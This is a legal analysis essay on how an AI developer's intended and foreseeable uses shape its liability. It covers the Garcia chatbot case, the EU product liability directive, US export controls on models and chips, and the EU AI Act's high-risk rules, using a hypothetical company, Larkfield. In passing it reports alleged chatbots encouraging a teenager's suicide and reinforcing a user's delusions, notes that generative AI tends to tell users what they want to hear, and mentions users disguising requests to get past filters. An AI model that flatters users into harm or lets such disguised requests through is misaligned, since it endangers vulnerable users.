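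This distinction is easier to apply to Lyft than to a chatbot. An age check is plainly part of an app's design, but a character's stutter is both a design choice and a form of expression, as is its insistence that it is a real person. *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* (2025), a post on Eric Goldman's blog, criticized the ruling and suggested that the tragic facts and the novelty of the technology had "flummoxed" the judge.

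Foreseeability mattered most to the negligence claim. In Florida, a person whose conduct creates a general and foreseeable risk to others has a duty to take precautions if they can control that risk. Conway found that Garcia had alleged enough to establish this duty. In *What the Megan Garcia case tells us about AI Liability*, Sayidali explains that it is enough that a developer should have anticipated the kinds of harm such a chatbot might cause to minors, even if it did not foresee a particular teenager's suicide. Sayidali adds that Florida's threshold is low and that the same facts might not be enough in a state with a stricter test.

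Google had not distributed the app, but Garcia alleged that it had made one of the app's components. Under Florida law, the maker of a component is liable if the component is defective and causes the harm. The maker is also liable if it substantially participates in integrating the component into a product, and the integration makes the product defective and causes the harm. Garcia alleged that Google had originally built the underlying model, contributed technology to the app and supplied the computing infrastructure it depended on. Conway let this claim proceed too. She noted that it would not have been enough for Character Technologies merely to use technology similar to what Google had made public. Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide* reports that Google denied creating any component of the app.

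This second route to component liability matters to any developer that sells its model to other businesses. If Larkfield only supplied a standard model to a companion app, a claimant would probably have to show that the model itself was defective. If Larkfield's engineers spent months helping the app's maker tune the model for romantic conversation, the claimant could rely on that work instead. The work would also be good evidence that Larkfield intended the use.

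No jury decided whether Garcia's allegations were true. Ramakrishnan reports in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* that Character.AI and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle her case and four related ones. He also lists complaints against OpenAI, including *Raine v. OpenAI*, filed in August 2025, and seven more filed in California on a single day that November. The *Raine* complaint alleges that ChatGPT encouraged an underage user to take his own life. Another complaint, from December 2025, alleges that ChatGPT reinforced a man's delusion that his mother was plotting against him, and that he then killed her.

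Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026), a guide for lawyers, treats *Garcia* as part of a trend in which courts examine the design of social media platforms, and now chatbots, as they would that of a physical product. Ramakrishnan is more cautious and notes that no state court has clearly settled whether software is a product or a service. His caution seems right because *Garcia* is a preliminary ruling by one federal trial judge and does not bind other courts.

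### The European directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) treats both installed and cloud-based software as products, and treats the provider of an AI system as a manufacturer. Member states must write the directive into national law by 9 December 2026, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*. The directive applies only to products that reach the market after that date, and the 1985 directive continues to govern earlier ones. Developers and claimants may therefore argue over whether an updated model is a new product.

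A product is defective under the directive if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider its "reasonably foreseeable use", which includes misuse that is "not unreasonable under the circumstances". The European Union's examples of such misuse are a machine operator's loss of concentration and the predictable behaviour of children. A warning cannot by itself make an otherwise defective product safe. A manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes. Larkfield therefore could not defend itself just by saying that it did not expect what its chatbot did.

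The directive would compensate only some of the harm in Larkfield's case. It covers death, physical injury, medically recognized psychological harm, and certain damage to property and data. An older applicant whom the chatbot ranked last could not use it to claim for discrimination. A classmate whose face appeared in a sexual image could not claim for the invasion of privacy alone, but might have a claim if the image caused a recognized psychological illness. The user's request for the image would not reduce Larkfield's liability if the chatbot was defective, because the directive does not allow a reduction for a third party's conduct.

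A patient who took too much medicine on the chatbot's advice would have suffered a kind of harm the directive covers, but Larkfield could argue that the advice was only information. The directive excludes information, such as the content of an e-book, from its definition of a product. The patient could reply that software is a product and that Larkfield's software generated the advice. The patient has the better argument, because an e-book's text is fixed before anyone buys it, while a chatbot composes its answer in response to the user.

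The directive also makes it easier to prove a defect. In the text the Council of the European Union published in September 2024, a claimant who presents a plausible case can ask the court to make the defendant disclose relevant evidence, subject to protection for trade secrets. The court presumes that the product was defective if the defendant fails to disclose that evidence, or if the product obviously malfunctioned during reasonably foreseeable use. Where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a claimant may need to show only that a defect is likely. The defendant can rebut these presumptions.

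A developer sued as a manufacturer can avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available at the time, unless a member state has removed this defence. The test is the most advanced knowledge accessible to anyone, so a developer can't rely on its own failure to study its model. If another company builds Larkfield's model into a health app, Larkfield can avoid liability as a component maker by showing that the app's design caused the defect.

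A company that substantially modifies a product and puts it back on the market becomes a manufacturer itself. Where safety rules set no threshold of their own, a modification can be substantial if it changes the product's purpose in a way that the original manufacturer did not foresee in its risk assessment, and also increases the risk or changes its nature. This gives developers an awkward incentive to assess fewer uses. The more uses Larkfield considers in its risk assessment, the harder it is to argue that a customer who adapted the model for one of them substantially modified it.

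### Whether foreseeability has a limit

*Larsen* concerned one hazard of one ordinary activity, whereas Larkfield can foresee that people will ask its chatbot about medicines, electrical wiring and wild mushrooms they have picked, and that some will be harmed in each case. Holding it liable for every foreseeable injury would have much the same result as a rule that it intends every use.

But a claimant has to prove more than foreseeability. The court in *Larsen* endorsed a general negligence test, which weighs the likelihood and gravity of a harm against the burden of preventing it. Suppose four million people use Larkfield's chatbot and 12 of them are seriously hurt each year after following its advice on doses. Larkfield could spend $300,000 a year to display the official maximum dose beside every such answer, which would prevent six of the injuries for $50,000 each. A jury could easily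 conclude that Larkfield should have done so. Refusing every question about medicine might prevent all 12 injuries, but it would also deprive many people of correct answers, including some that would have kept them safe. The injuries are equally foreseeable whichever precaution a jury considers, but only displaying the maximum dose is clearly reasonable.

The requirement of a reasonable alternative design works similarly. According to Eric Goldman's blog, generative AI tends to tell users what they want to hear, so the kind of "encouragement" alleged in *Garcia* is currently inherent in it. If so, a claimant may be unable to identify a safer model the developer could have used, but could still propose a safer app, with age checks and a way to block sexual content. A defence based on this tendency would also weaken if developers learned to make their models less agreeable, because courts following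 *Larsen* judge a design by the state of the art.

Misuse is a weaker reason to exclude a foreseeable use. In *Schemel v. General Motors Corporation*, decided a year after *Evans*, the Seventh Circuit found no duty to guard against a wantonly negligent driver's misuse of a car's power. *Huff* later overruled that decision so far as it rested on *Evans*. Developers also have particular difficulty calling deliberate misuse unforeseeable, because many test their models against it before release. The European wording may help them more, because a court could find it unreasonable for a user to spend an evening disguising a request to get past Larkfield's filters, even though that behaviour is foreseeable.

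Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, would rely mainly on negligence, which requires only reasonable care. Courts applying it can consider a model's benefits to people other than its developer and users. He fears that stricter liability would lead developers to withhold useful abilities. Negligence can also cover cases where nobody sold a product, such as the theft of a poorly secured model or the dangerous use of a model inside the developer's own company.

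Ramakrishnan would nevertheless expand negligence in two ways. First, he proposes a duty to take care not to release AI agents whose actions would be crimes or intentional wrongs if a person committed them. Developers currently owe no general duty to avoid causing purely financial or emotional harm, so a customer defrauded by a careless developer's AI sales agent may have no negligence claim against anyone. Second, he would let a claimant reach a jury by showing that a model had clearly malfunctioned, without other evidence of carelessness. In a stronger version of this second proposal, the developer would then have to prove that it had been careful.

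The first proposal limits the duty by the kind of conduct involved rather than by whether the developer could foresee it. A court would compare the model's behaviour with fraud or assault and would not have to decide what the developer wanted, which is an advantage when a model has no particular purpose. The comparison may be difficult, though, because fraud by a person requires an intention to deceive, and a court would need some way to distinguish a deceptive model from one that is wrong.

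Both product liability and negligence may also discourage developers from researching risks. Sayidali notes that a developer's internal tests and safety evaluations can be evidence that it should have foreseen a harm. Ramakrishnan warns that developers may therefore investigate and disclose less, and he argues for regulation that ensures they do both before anyone is hurt. An objective standard only partly solves this problem. A developer that runs no tests is still responsible for what a reasonable developer would have discovered, but this is harder for a claimant to prove without the developer's own results.

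### When purpose still matters

Proof of intended use can raise the level of safety a court expects. Under the European directive, judges consider the specific needs of the product's intended users. If Larkfield released a version of its chatbot for children, a court would expect it to be safer than one for adults. This intention would also settle most arguments about foreseeability, because Larkfield could hardly claim it didn't expect children to use it.

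Plaintiffs in product liability cases can also bring claims that depend on the defendant's state of mind. Garcia, for example, had to show actual knowledge for her claim that Google aided and abetted Character Technologies. Conway let that claim proceed, relying on alleged internal reports about the dangers of an earlier Google model and on services that Google had adapted to Character Technologies' needs. Conway dismissed only the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress, which requires outrageous conduct that is intentional or reckless. That claim failed because the alleged conduct was not outrageous enough and was not directed at Garcia herself.

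Purpose can also affect how much a defendant has to pay. American courts award punitive damages on top of compensation to punish a defendant, and carelessness is generally not enough to justify them. In California, where many of the cases against OpenAI began, the Civil Code requires clear and convincing evidence of malice, oppression or fraud. Malice includes both an intention to injure and despicable conduct in wilful and conscious disregard of other people's safety. If the defendant is a company, the claimant generally has to connect that state of mind to an officer, director or managing agent.

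A patient could therefore win compensation from Larkfield without showing that anyone there had thought about medicines. To win punitive damages too, the patient would need much stronger evidence, such as messages showing that a director was told the chatbot's answers were injuring people and then ordered the engineers to remove a warning because it was driving users away. A jury could find from those messages that the director knew of the danger and chose to ignore it, even though they would not prove that he wanted anyone to be hurt.

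## How do export rules decide what a developer knew about end use?

An exporter has to assess its customer before the sale, whereas in a product liability case the court looks back after an injury at what the maker should have expected. Governments restrict exports mainly to keep weapons, and the means of making them, away from hostile states and armed groups. An exporter can break the law by delivering an ordinary product if it knows the buyer plans a forbidden use. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, administers the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), the main export rules for commercial goods, software and technology.

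Whether an export needs a licence often depends on what the developer made the item for and what the particular recipient will do with it, which export lawyers call the end use. The developer's purpose matters wherever the Commerce Control List, BIS's list of controlled items, covers things "specially designed" for some function. End use can matter even for an item that is not on the list. It concerns the customer's purpose rather than the developer's, and officials have to establish what the developer knew about that purpose.

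### Awareness of a high probability

The US Export Administration Regulations define knowledge broadly. According to the text quoted on NYU's Compliance & Enforcement blog, a person knows of a circumstance if he is sure that it exists or is substantially certain to occur, or if he has "an awareness of a high probability of its existence or future occurrence". Officials may infer that awareness from evidence that he consciously disregarded facts he knew or wilfully avoided learning others. Inferring knowledge from disregard alone goes further than the patent test for wilful blindness, which requires deliberate steps to avoid the truth.

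Unlike the *Model Penal Code*, the EAR apply the high-probability standard to future events, such as what a customer will do with a delivery next year, and make no exception for honest belief. An exporter's sincere trust in a customer would still be some evidence that the exporter was not aware of a high probability of misuse.

The EAR's definition of "knowledge" does not cover everything a careful exporter would have noticed. In 2004, BIS proposed adding a "reasonable person" standard, but the change never took effect. The EAR treats "reason to know", which sounds like negligence, as only a variant of "knowledge".

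The definition also doesn't say when a company, rather than just one of its employees, knows something. Export Law Blog raised this problem when BIS charged Amplifier Research with acting with knowledge of illegal exports. In its guidance to exporters, BIS partly answers the question by warning that officials can impute an employee's knowledge to the company.

### Red flags

In that guidance, "Know Your Customer", BIS tells exporters to look for red flags, meaning abnormal circumstances that suggest a forbidden use, user or destination. If the information a firm receives in the ordinary course of business contains none, the firm can generally rely on what the customer tells it and has no duty to investigate. If there are red flags, the firm must ask about the end use, end user and final destination, then reconsider everything it has learned. It can go ahead if the customer's explanation resolves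 its doubts. Otherwise, it should drop the sale or submit the facts to BIS, for instance in a licence application, and wait.

A firm that has to investigate only after it notices warning signs might prefer to avoid noticing them. BIS therefore warns exporters not to "self-blind", for example by having sales staff tell customers not to discuss the end use. Such a policy would not protect the firm, and officials would usually treat it as an aggravating factor.

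The published list contains 29 red flags. In one, a small bakery orders several sophisticated lasers. In others, a buyer wants a product without knowing how it performs, offers to pay cash for an expensive item that buyers normally finance, or turns down routine installation and training. Some innocent customers do these things too, but buyers with something to hide probably do them far more often, which makes each red flag strong evidence that a buyer is hiding something.

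Two red flags about advanced computer chips concern the customer's own statements. BIS treats it as a warning when a customer promises not to make advanced chips with equipment that buyers typically use for little else, so the promise is not enough on its own. BIS also tells exporters to check whether, before 7 October 2022, the customer advertised that it could make advanced chips. The United States announced sweeping controls on those chips that day. Until then, a Chinese chipmaker had little reason to play down its abilities, so its older advertisements are better evidence than its newer ones.

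Much of the list covers packaging, shipping routes and freight forwarders, so it applies better to physical goods than to chatbots. Even the bakery example is less helpful for a general-purpose model. A bakery has no obvious need for lasers, but it could use Larkfield's chatbot to write menus, answer customers and plan deliveries. Because the model is useful to almost any business, a mismatch between the product and the buyer will appear only in something more specific, such as a request to fine-tune the model on military data.

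### Weapons and military uses

Part 744 of the EAR sets out the forbidden end uses. Three of its sections prohibit unlicensed exports for defined nuclear, missile, and chemical and biological weapons activities, as BIS's *General provisions* explains. These rules, which lawyers call catch-alls, cover anything "subject to the EAR", even an ordinary laptop, if the exporter knows of the use. They suit general-purpose models well because officials need to decide only what the exporter knew about one recipient, not what the model is for in general.

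The rule on other military uses is narrower because, for most of the countries it covers, BIS restricts only items on a separate list. A developer may therefore need no licence even if it knows that a foreign army uses its chatbot to draft letters. It would face serious legal risk if it knew that a weapons laboratory was using the same chatbot to design a nuclear device.

Part 744 also restricts the support that Americans and American companies may give to certain end uses, even if they export nothing. BIS extended this restriction to certain military-intelligence uses in *Expansion of Certain End-Use and End-User Controls and Controls on Specific Activities* (2021). The text in the eCFR, the government's online copy of federal regulations, covers military-intelligence users in China, Russia, Belarus and several other countries, as well as weapons programmes. Forbidden "support" includes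 moving an item between two foreign countries, even if the item is outside the EAR, and performing a service that the person knows "may assist or benefit" the forbidden use. The connection between the service and that use can be loose, but the person must know of it. In *End-Use and End-User Based Export Controls, Including U.S. Persons Activities Controls* (2024), BIS proposed extending the restriction to defined military and intelligence users and to military production.

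### Proving what an item was made for

When an entry on the Commerce Control List covers "specially designed" items, exporters apply a two-part test from BIS's *Definitions of Terms*. The first part covers any item that, as a result of its development, has properties "peculiarly responsible" for the performance or function described in the entry. It also covers parts, components, accessories, attachments and software for use in or with a listed item.

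BIS illustrates the "peculiarly responsible" condition with an entry on equipment for setting off explosives electrically. The entry does not cover a garage door opener, although somebody could use its encoded signal to detonate a bomb. The opener has a short range and simple encoding, and none of its features are specific to explosives. The entry would cover a transmitter that its developer had given a longer range, encoding that prevents interference, and signals specific to blasting caps, and that combination is strong evidence of purpose because only a detonator needs it.

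The second part of the test excludes some items that the first part covers, but it applies only to parts, components, accessories, attachments and software. In the table, "lightly controlled" products are those that BIS controls only for anti-terrorism reasons.

| Release | What the exporter must show | Documents from development needed? |
|---|---|---|
| (b)(1) | An official determination placed the item outside any "specially designed" entry | No |
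| (b)(2) | The item is a screw, washer, spring, wire or similar hardware | No |
| (b)(3) | The item matches one used in an unlisted or lightly controlled product that is or was in production | No |
| (b)(4) | The developer knew the item was for use with both controlled products and unlisted or lightly controlled ones | Yes |
| (b)(5) | The developer made the item for general use, without knowledge of use with a particular product or type of product | Yes |
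| (b)(6) | The developer knew the item was for use only with unlisted products, or with unlisted and lightly controlled ones | Yes |

For the last three releases, the exporter must have documents "contemporaneous with" the item's development that, "in their totality", establish what the developer knew. BIS gives contracts, design concepts, marketing plans and declarations in patent applications as examples. An exporter without such documents cannot use these releases, even if its account of the project is true.

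This is the most explicit rule in any of these fields on how a developer proves its purpose. It specifies what kind of evidence the developer needs, when that evidence must have been written, and that missing evidence counts against the developer. The developer has to prove that it was working for the general market, whereas in *Cox* the music companies had to prove that the provider intended infringement.

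Documents written during development are better evidence than later ones because their writers usually did not know which answer would later be convenient. A company familiar with the rule could still begin every project with a memo declaring it general-purpose, but this tactic is less useful because officials must consider the documents together. If Larkfield's memo said that a piece of software was for anybody, but its marketing plan named three makers of military drones, officials would have good reason to disbelieve the memo.

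"Knowledge" has its broad meaning here too, so a developer that thought it highly probable that drone makers would build its software into their products could not easily claim the general-use release, even if it also hoped for other customers. It might qualify under (b)(4) instead if it had documents showing that it also expected the software to be used in uncontrolled products.

The developer of a large AI model probably could not use any of these releases for the model's weights, the numbers learned in training that let anyone who has them run the model. The second part of the test covers software but not technology, a separate group on the Commerce Control List. In 2025, BIS created an entry for model weights and numbered it 4E091, where the E denotes technology.

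### Model weights and training

The outgoing Biden administration created the entry for weights. Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025) describes it as a control on certain advanced "closed-weight" models, whose developers keep the weights private. BIS selected the models by how much computation had gone into training them, so it did not have to determine anyone's purpose. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025). BIS formally removed the entry in November 2026. One of the red flags concerned cloud companies that help foreign customers train models covered by the entry, so the removal left it with nothing to apply to.

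Private weights therefore no longer have their own export control, but the catch-all controls still apply. An American developer would need a licence to send its weights to a laboratory if it knew the laboratory would use them to design chemical weapons.

The EAR generally do not apply to technology and software that a developer has made public without restrictions on passing it on. A developer that posts its weights online this way does not have to investigate the people who download them, even though it can be practically certain that some have bad intentions. It has fewer questions to ask than a developer that sells copies to selected customers, despite giving up all control over its model. The restriction on support still applies to Americans, so an American engineer who knowingly helped a foreign weapons programme adapt published weights could need a licence.

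On the day it abandoned the weights rule, BIS also issued guidance on training AI models. A company may need a licence to supply advanced chips to a cloud provider if it knows that the provider will use them to train a model for a business headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo, and that the model will be used for weapons or military intelligence. BIS warned Americans that helping with such training could count as support.

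An exporter will seldom have direct evidence of how a model that does not exist yet will be used. The training plans for a general-purpose model may look the same whether the client is a search company or an intelligence service. Evidence about the client, such as a contract with an army, is usually more informative than evidence about the model.

### Remote access to chips

BIS has since relied more on who the customer is. In May 2026, it restated that a licence is required to supply chips to businesses headquartered in China or the other embargoed countries, wherever the chips are located. BIS (2026) traced this requirement to rules older than the ones it had abandoned. But a company could rent computing power from a foreign data centre without receiving any chips. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) recounts that BIS advised in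 2009, and again in 2014, that supplying computing capacity through the cloud was not subject to the EAR.

BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November, narrows this gap. An exporter now needs a licence for advanced chips if it knows they will go to a data centre that supplies significant computing power to companies headquartered in Macau or an embargoed country, or to their subsidiaries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the length of the numbers it processes. About 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips would reach it. Operators must combine the totals for data centres they have linked to work as one.

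The duty continues after the sale. If a data centre begins with permitted customers and later supplies a Chinese company above the threshold, whoever makes that change needs a licence, even if they had no part in the original purchase. Data centres that were already supplying such companies have 90 days to obtain one.

Under this rule, BIS does not have to show that anyone knew what the Chinese company's models were for. It justifies the restriction by what such computing power makes possible, including more effective weapons and cyber-espionage. In place of evidence of purpose, it uses the location of the customer's headquarters and the quantity of computing. The rule is much easier to administer than the May 2025 guidance, but it restricts companies with harmless plans too. BIS exempts one particular use, commercial recommender systems, which choose what online shops and social media companies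 show people.

BIS has also used a presumption to avoid arguments about what a chip is for. Under its *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), the factories that make and package certain advanced chips must presume that the chips belong in a strict control category and that the designer designed or marketed them for data centres. Morrison Foerster reports that the November rule gives some designers fewer ways to overcome the presumption, depending on where they or their parent companies are based.

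### The European rule on surveillance

The EU's catch-all rule for surveillance technology depends on both what a product was designed for and what its exporter knows about its intended use. Article 5 of Regulation (EU) 2021/821, the EU's main law on exporting products with civilian and military uses, applies to "cyber-surveillance items" that are not on the EU's control list. These are products specially designed for watching people covertly through data from information and telecommunication systems. If an exporter's checks make it aware that such a product is intended for internal repression, or for serious violations of human rights or humanitarian law, it must notify its national authority, which then decides whether to require a licence.

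The European Commission's October 2024 guidelines on this rule interpret "specially designed" to mean that covert surveillance was the main purpose of the product's development, though not necessarily its only possible use. Facial recognition software does not automatically qualify, because people also use it for tasks such as confirming someone's identity. To be "aware", an exporter must have positive knowledge of the intended misuse, and knowing that misuse is possible is not enough. But the exporter must find out enough to assess the risk.

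An exporter that recognized only a high probability of misuse would have knowledge under the EAR but could argue that it was not "aware" in the European sense. Member states may close this gap by requiring a licence when an exporter has grounds for suspicion. The design condition makes a larger difference for general-purpose models. Larkfield's chatbot may be able to pick out one face in hundreds of photographs, but Larkfield did not develop it mainly for secret surveillance, so Article 5 would probably not apply even if a police force told the company it wanted to track dissidents. The American catch-alls for weapons have no such condition, so a developer cannot escape them by showing that its product is general-purpose.

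### An order with two red flags

Suppose Larkfield is an American company, and a new foreign customer orders a year of access to its model through an API, which lets the customer's own software send requests to the model. The customer wants a version that Larkfield has fine-tuned for planning chemical production. But the customer's website sells restaurant furniture, and the customer turns down the free training that almost every business customer accepts. Larkfield has two red flags: the product does not fit the buyer's business, and the buyer has refused routine training.

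Larkfield first has to work out which rules apply. Wiley notes that BIS has not historically treated remote use of software on an American server as an export if foreign users cannot download the software and receive no code, licence key or controlled technology. Ordinary API access may therefore not be an export, while sending the customer a copy of the fine-tuned weights would be. But fine-tuning and running a model are also services, and the restriction on support could apply to them if Larkfield knew they might assist a weapons programme.

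Larkfield should ask what the customer plans to make, who will use the model and where, whether the customer is buying for somebody else, and who owns it. It should also check the names against the government's lists of restricted parties. When there are red flags, Larkfield needs evidence it can check, because an assurance that the work is harmless is not enough. If the customer explains that a sister company makes varnish for the furniture and already has chemists trained on similar software, Larkfield could ask for the sister company's registration and contact it directly. If these checks confirm the explanation, Larkfield can proceed.

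A rough calculation shows how much the customer's answer matters. Suppose that one such order in 10,000 is for a chemical weapons programme, and that each red flag appears in half of those orders and in 1% of innocent ones. If the red flags are independent, finding both raises the probability of a weapons purpose from 0.01% to about 20%. If a customer with a weapons purpose is also ten times as likely as an innocent one to refuse to explain the order, a refusal raises the probability to about 71%. The EAR do not define "high probability" numerically, but officials could make a much stronger case at 71% than at 20%. After a refusal, Larkfield should turn down the order or apply to BIS and wait for a decision.

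If Larkfield never asks, that does not automatically prove knowledge. BIS states that its guidance does not change or interpret the EAR, and on these figures the order was still probably innocent. But if the customer turns out to be working for a chemical weapons programme, officials could argue that Larkfield consciously disregarded both red flags, and infer that it was aware of a high probability of such use. Their argument would be stronger if a manager had told the salesperson to stop asking questions. They would not have to show that anyone at Larkfield wanted the customer to succeed. BIS could seek a civil penalty or bar the company from exporting. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows criminal fines of up to $1 million for a wilful violation and, for individuals, up to 20 years in prison.

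## Can a developer fix its intended use by what it says?

Product regulators begin with what a company says about its own product. Article 3(12) of the AI Act defines a system's intended purpose as the use its provider intends, including the context and conditions of that use, as specified in the provider's instructions, promotional and sales materials, statements and technical documentation. Since the provider writes all of these, a developer might hope to control which legal duties apply to it by how it describes its system.

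### The Commission's draft guidelines

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain how to apply this definition when deciding whether a system is high-risk (software for screening job applicants is one example). Providers classify their own systems, under the supervision of national market surveillance authorities. The Commission asks each provider to describe its system's functions and intended use unambiguously, covering every context of use if there are several.

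For a general-purpose system, the Commission would read the instructions, contracts, terms of service, usage policy, marketing and technical documentation together. If these present the system as "broadly applicable" and do not consistently limit its use or exclude high-risk uses, the Commission would treat high-risk uses as part of its intended purpose, particularly where the system's abilities make them feasible and reasonably foreseeable. A provider cannot rely on an exclusion in its terms of service if its "overall presentation, examples, or product positioning" promotes the excluded use. Limits have to be clear, concrete and coherent across all the materials.

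This is close to a rule that a maker intends every use, except that the maker can opt out. To avoid being treated as a supplier of recruitment software, Larkfield would have to say consistently that its chatbot is not for recruitment.

The draft fits awkwardly with the Act's definition of "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as use outside the intended purpose, because under that definition foreseeability alone cannot make a use part of the intended purpose. The Commission could answer that it starts from the provider's own words. On this reading, a company that advertises help with any task at work has made a claim that covers recruitment, and foreseeability only confirms that customers will believe the claim. This is a fair way to read a sweeping advertisement, but it is less convincing for a developer that says very little, because Article 3(12) refers to the use that the provider has specified.

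The European Commission published the draft on 19 May 2026. It extended the consultation to 23 July and said it would adopt the final guidelines by the end of the year, according to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*. Even the final guidelines will not be binding, because only the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) can interpret the Act authoritatively. National authorities will probably still start from the Commission's reading.

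Providers also have longer to prepare than under the original Act. An amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, took effect on 27 July 2026, the National Law Review reported. The regulation moved the start of the high-risk rules for stand-alone systems, including those for recruitment, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI built into products with their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices, the new date is 2 August 2028, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

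### A chatbot that ranks CVs

Suppose Larkfield's terms of service forbid customers from using its chatbot to screen job applicants, but a video on its home page shows an office manager pasting in 40 CVs and getting back a ranked list of the best ten.

Under the draft guidelines, the clause in Larkfield's terms clearly does not remove recruitment from the chatbot's intended purpose, because the company's own promotional video shows the use that the clause forbids. Once the rules apply, Larkfield would have to meet the requirements for a high-risk system or stop presenting the chatbot this way.

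If Larkfield deletes the video but still advertises "one assistant for every task at work", the result is less certain. Its terms exclude recruitment, but its main slogan seems to include it, and a customer may never read the terms. Larkfield would be in a stronger position if it repeated the exclusion in the user guide, the sales presentations and the web page listing business uses. If it deleted both the video and the exclusion, the slogan alone would probably make the chatbot high-risk.

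Developers can satisfy much of this with standard wording. Annex III of the Act lists the stand-alone high-risk uses, in areas such as employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. A cautious developer could copy all of Annex III into every document it publishes, as a list of excluded uses. Customers would then know which uses the developer had not prepared the product for, but authorities would learn little about the developer's intentions, because developers with quite different plans would publish the same list.

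### When a customer changes the purpose

An exclusion can also determine who has to meet the high-risk requirements. In the draft, the European Commission summarizes three ways a deployer or another third party can take on a provider's obligations under Article 25(1). That party can put its own name or trademark on a high-risk system already on the market, or substantially modify such a system so that it remains high-risk. It can also change the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, including a general-purpose one, so that it becomes high-risk.

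Suppose a staffing agency buys access to Larkfield's chatbot, writes instructions for scoring applicants and offers the result to its clients as a recruitment tool. If Larkfield consistently excluded recruitment, the chatbot was not high-risk on that ground, and the agency changed the chatbot's purpose. The agency would then become the provider of a high-risk system, with duties it may not have expected.

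If Larkfield had promoted the chatbot with the CV video, the chatbot would already have been high-risk when the agency bought it. The agency would not have turned an ordinary system into a high-risk one, so that part of Article 25 would not make the agency the provider. The agency might still become the provider by selling the tool under its own name.

The answer is less clear when an employer pastes CVs into the ordinary chatbot. One could argue that the employer has changed the system's purpose, or that it has only used the system in a way Larkfield forbade. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25, which may settle the question.

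These rules give Larkfield a good reason to write clear exclusions, but they may also leave the work to the agency, which is badly placed to do it. The agency knows which jobs it is filling and who applies, but it probably does not know what data Larkfield trained the model on or why the model marks down older candidates.

### Skinny labels and active encouragement

American law on inducement treats a broad description in almost the opposite way. In *Hikma Pharmaceuticals USA Inc. v. Amarin Pharma, Inc.* (4 June 2026), a unanimous US Supreme Court considered what a company's public statements can prove about whether it encouraged others to infringe a patent.

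Amarin makes Vascepa, a drug that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) first approved for people with very high levels of triglycerides, a type of fat in the blood. In 2019, the FDA approved a second and much more common use, reducing the risk of heart disease in certain patients who already take statins. Amarin held patents on the second use but had lost those on the first. Hikma could therefore sell a generic version for only the first use, with a "skinny label" that left out the patented use.

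Doctors and pharmacists routinely treat a generic drug as interchangeable with the original, whatever its label lists. Justice Jackson, who wrote the opinion, accepted that generic manufacturers "surely know (and perhaps even expect)" that people will use their products in infringing ways. As in *Cox*, knowledge was not enough. Amarin had to show that Hikma took active steps to encourage the infringement, and it relied on four sets of statements:

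- The label no longer carried an earlier warning that nobody had determined the drug's effect on heart disease in these patients. It still described a clinical study in which some patients took statins.
- A leaflet warned people with heart disease about side effects and noted that doctors sometimes prescribe medicines for unlisted purposes.
- Hikma's website gave the drug's category as "hypertriglyceridemia", which is broader than the severe form on the label, and gave its official rating as equivalent to Vascepa.
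- Press releases called the drug "generic Vascepa" and quoted sales figures that covered both uses.

The appeals court had let the case continue because a doctor could plausibly read these statements as encouragement to prescribe the drug for any approved use. The US Supreme Court rejected that test. Statements count only if they are designed to stimulate infringement, not merely if they could stimulate it.

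Some of Hikma's statements had an obvious innocent explanation. The law required its label to match Amarin's apart from the patented use, and generic manufacturers normally describe their products as equivalent to the original. A company that wanted only lawful sales would have made the same statements, so their likelihood ratio is close to 1. The missing warning did not count because it was an omission, and the Court required an affirmative act. Hikma compared the broad category on its website to calling a leukaemia treatment a "cancer drug", which does not tell doctors to prescribe it for every cancer, and Jackson accepted the comparison. The sales figures were even weaker evidence because they appeared in press releases for investors. A doctor would have had to find them, work out that they covered both uses, and take this as a hint.

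Hikma also argued, unsuccessfully, that encouragement must be express. A company can encourage infringement implicitly, as one of the distributors in *Grokster* did by naming a program to attract Napster's users, but the message must be clear to its audience. How people understand a statement therefore still matters, but it is not enough on its own.

Hikma did not dispute before the Court that Amarin had adequately alleged intent, so the decision concerned Hikma's acts. As under *Cox*, privately hoping for infringing sales does not make a company liable. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Patent Infringement Liability for "Skinny Label" Generic Drugs* (2026) describes the decision as part of a trend that includes *Cox* and predicts that it will affect patent cases about other technologies. The decision may also influence similar areas, such as trademark law, but it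 interprets the Patent Act, so a court hearing a claim about sexual images would not have to follow it.

If a court did follow it, Larkfield's slogan "make any picture you can imagine" would resemble the "cancer drug" description, because the slogan covers unlawful images without inviting anyone to make them. An advertisement with a photograph of a clothed actor and the words "see more of the stars" would be much riskier for the company, even though it never mentions nudity. Larkfield would also lack one of Hikma's best arguments, because no statute dictates what an AI company puts in its advertisements. It could still point to common industry practice if, for example, it had published its model's scores on a standard set of medical questions, as its competitors do.

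### Why the two rules differ

A broad slogan can count against a developer under the draft guidelines but carry almost no weight in an American inducement case. The difference makes sense because the AI Act determines who must do safety work, while inducement law holds one party liable for another's wrong.

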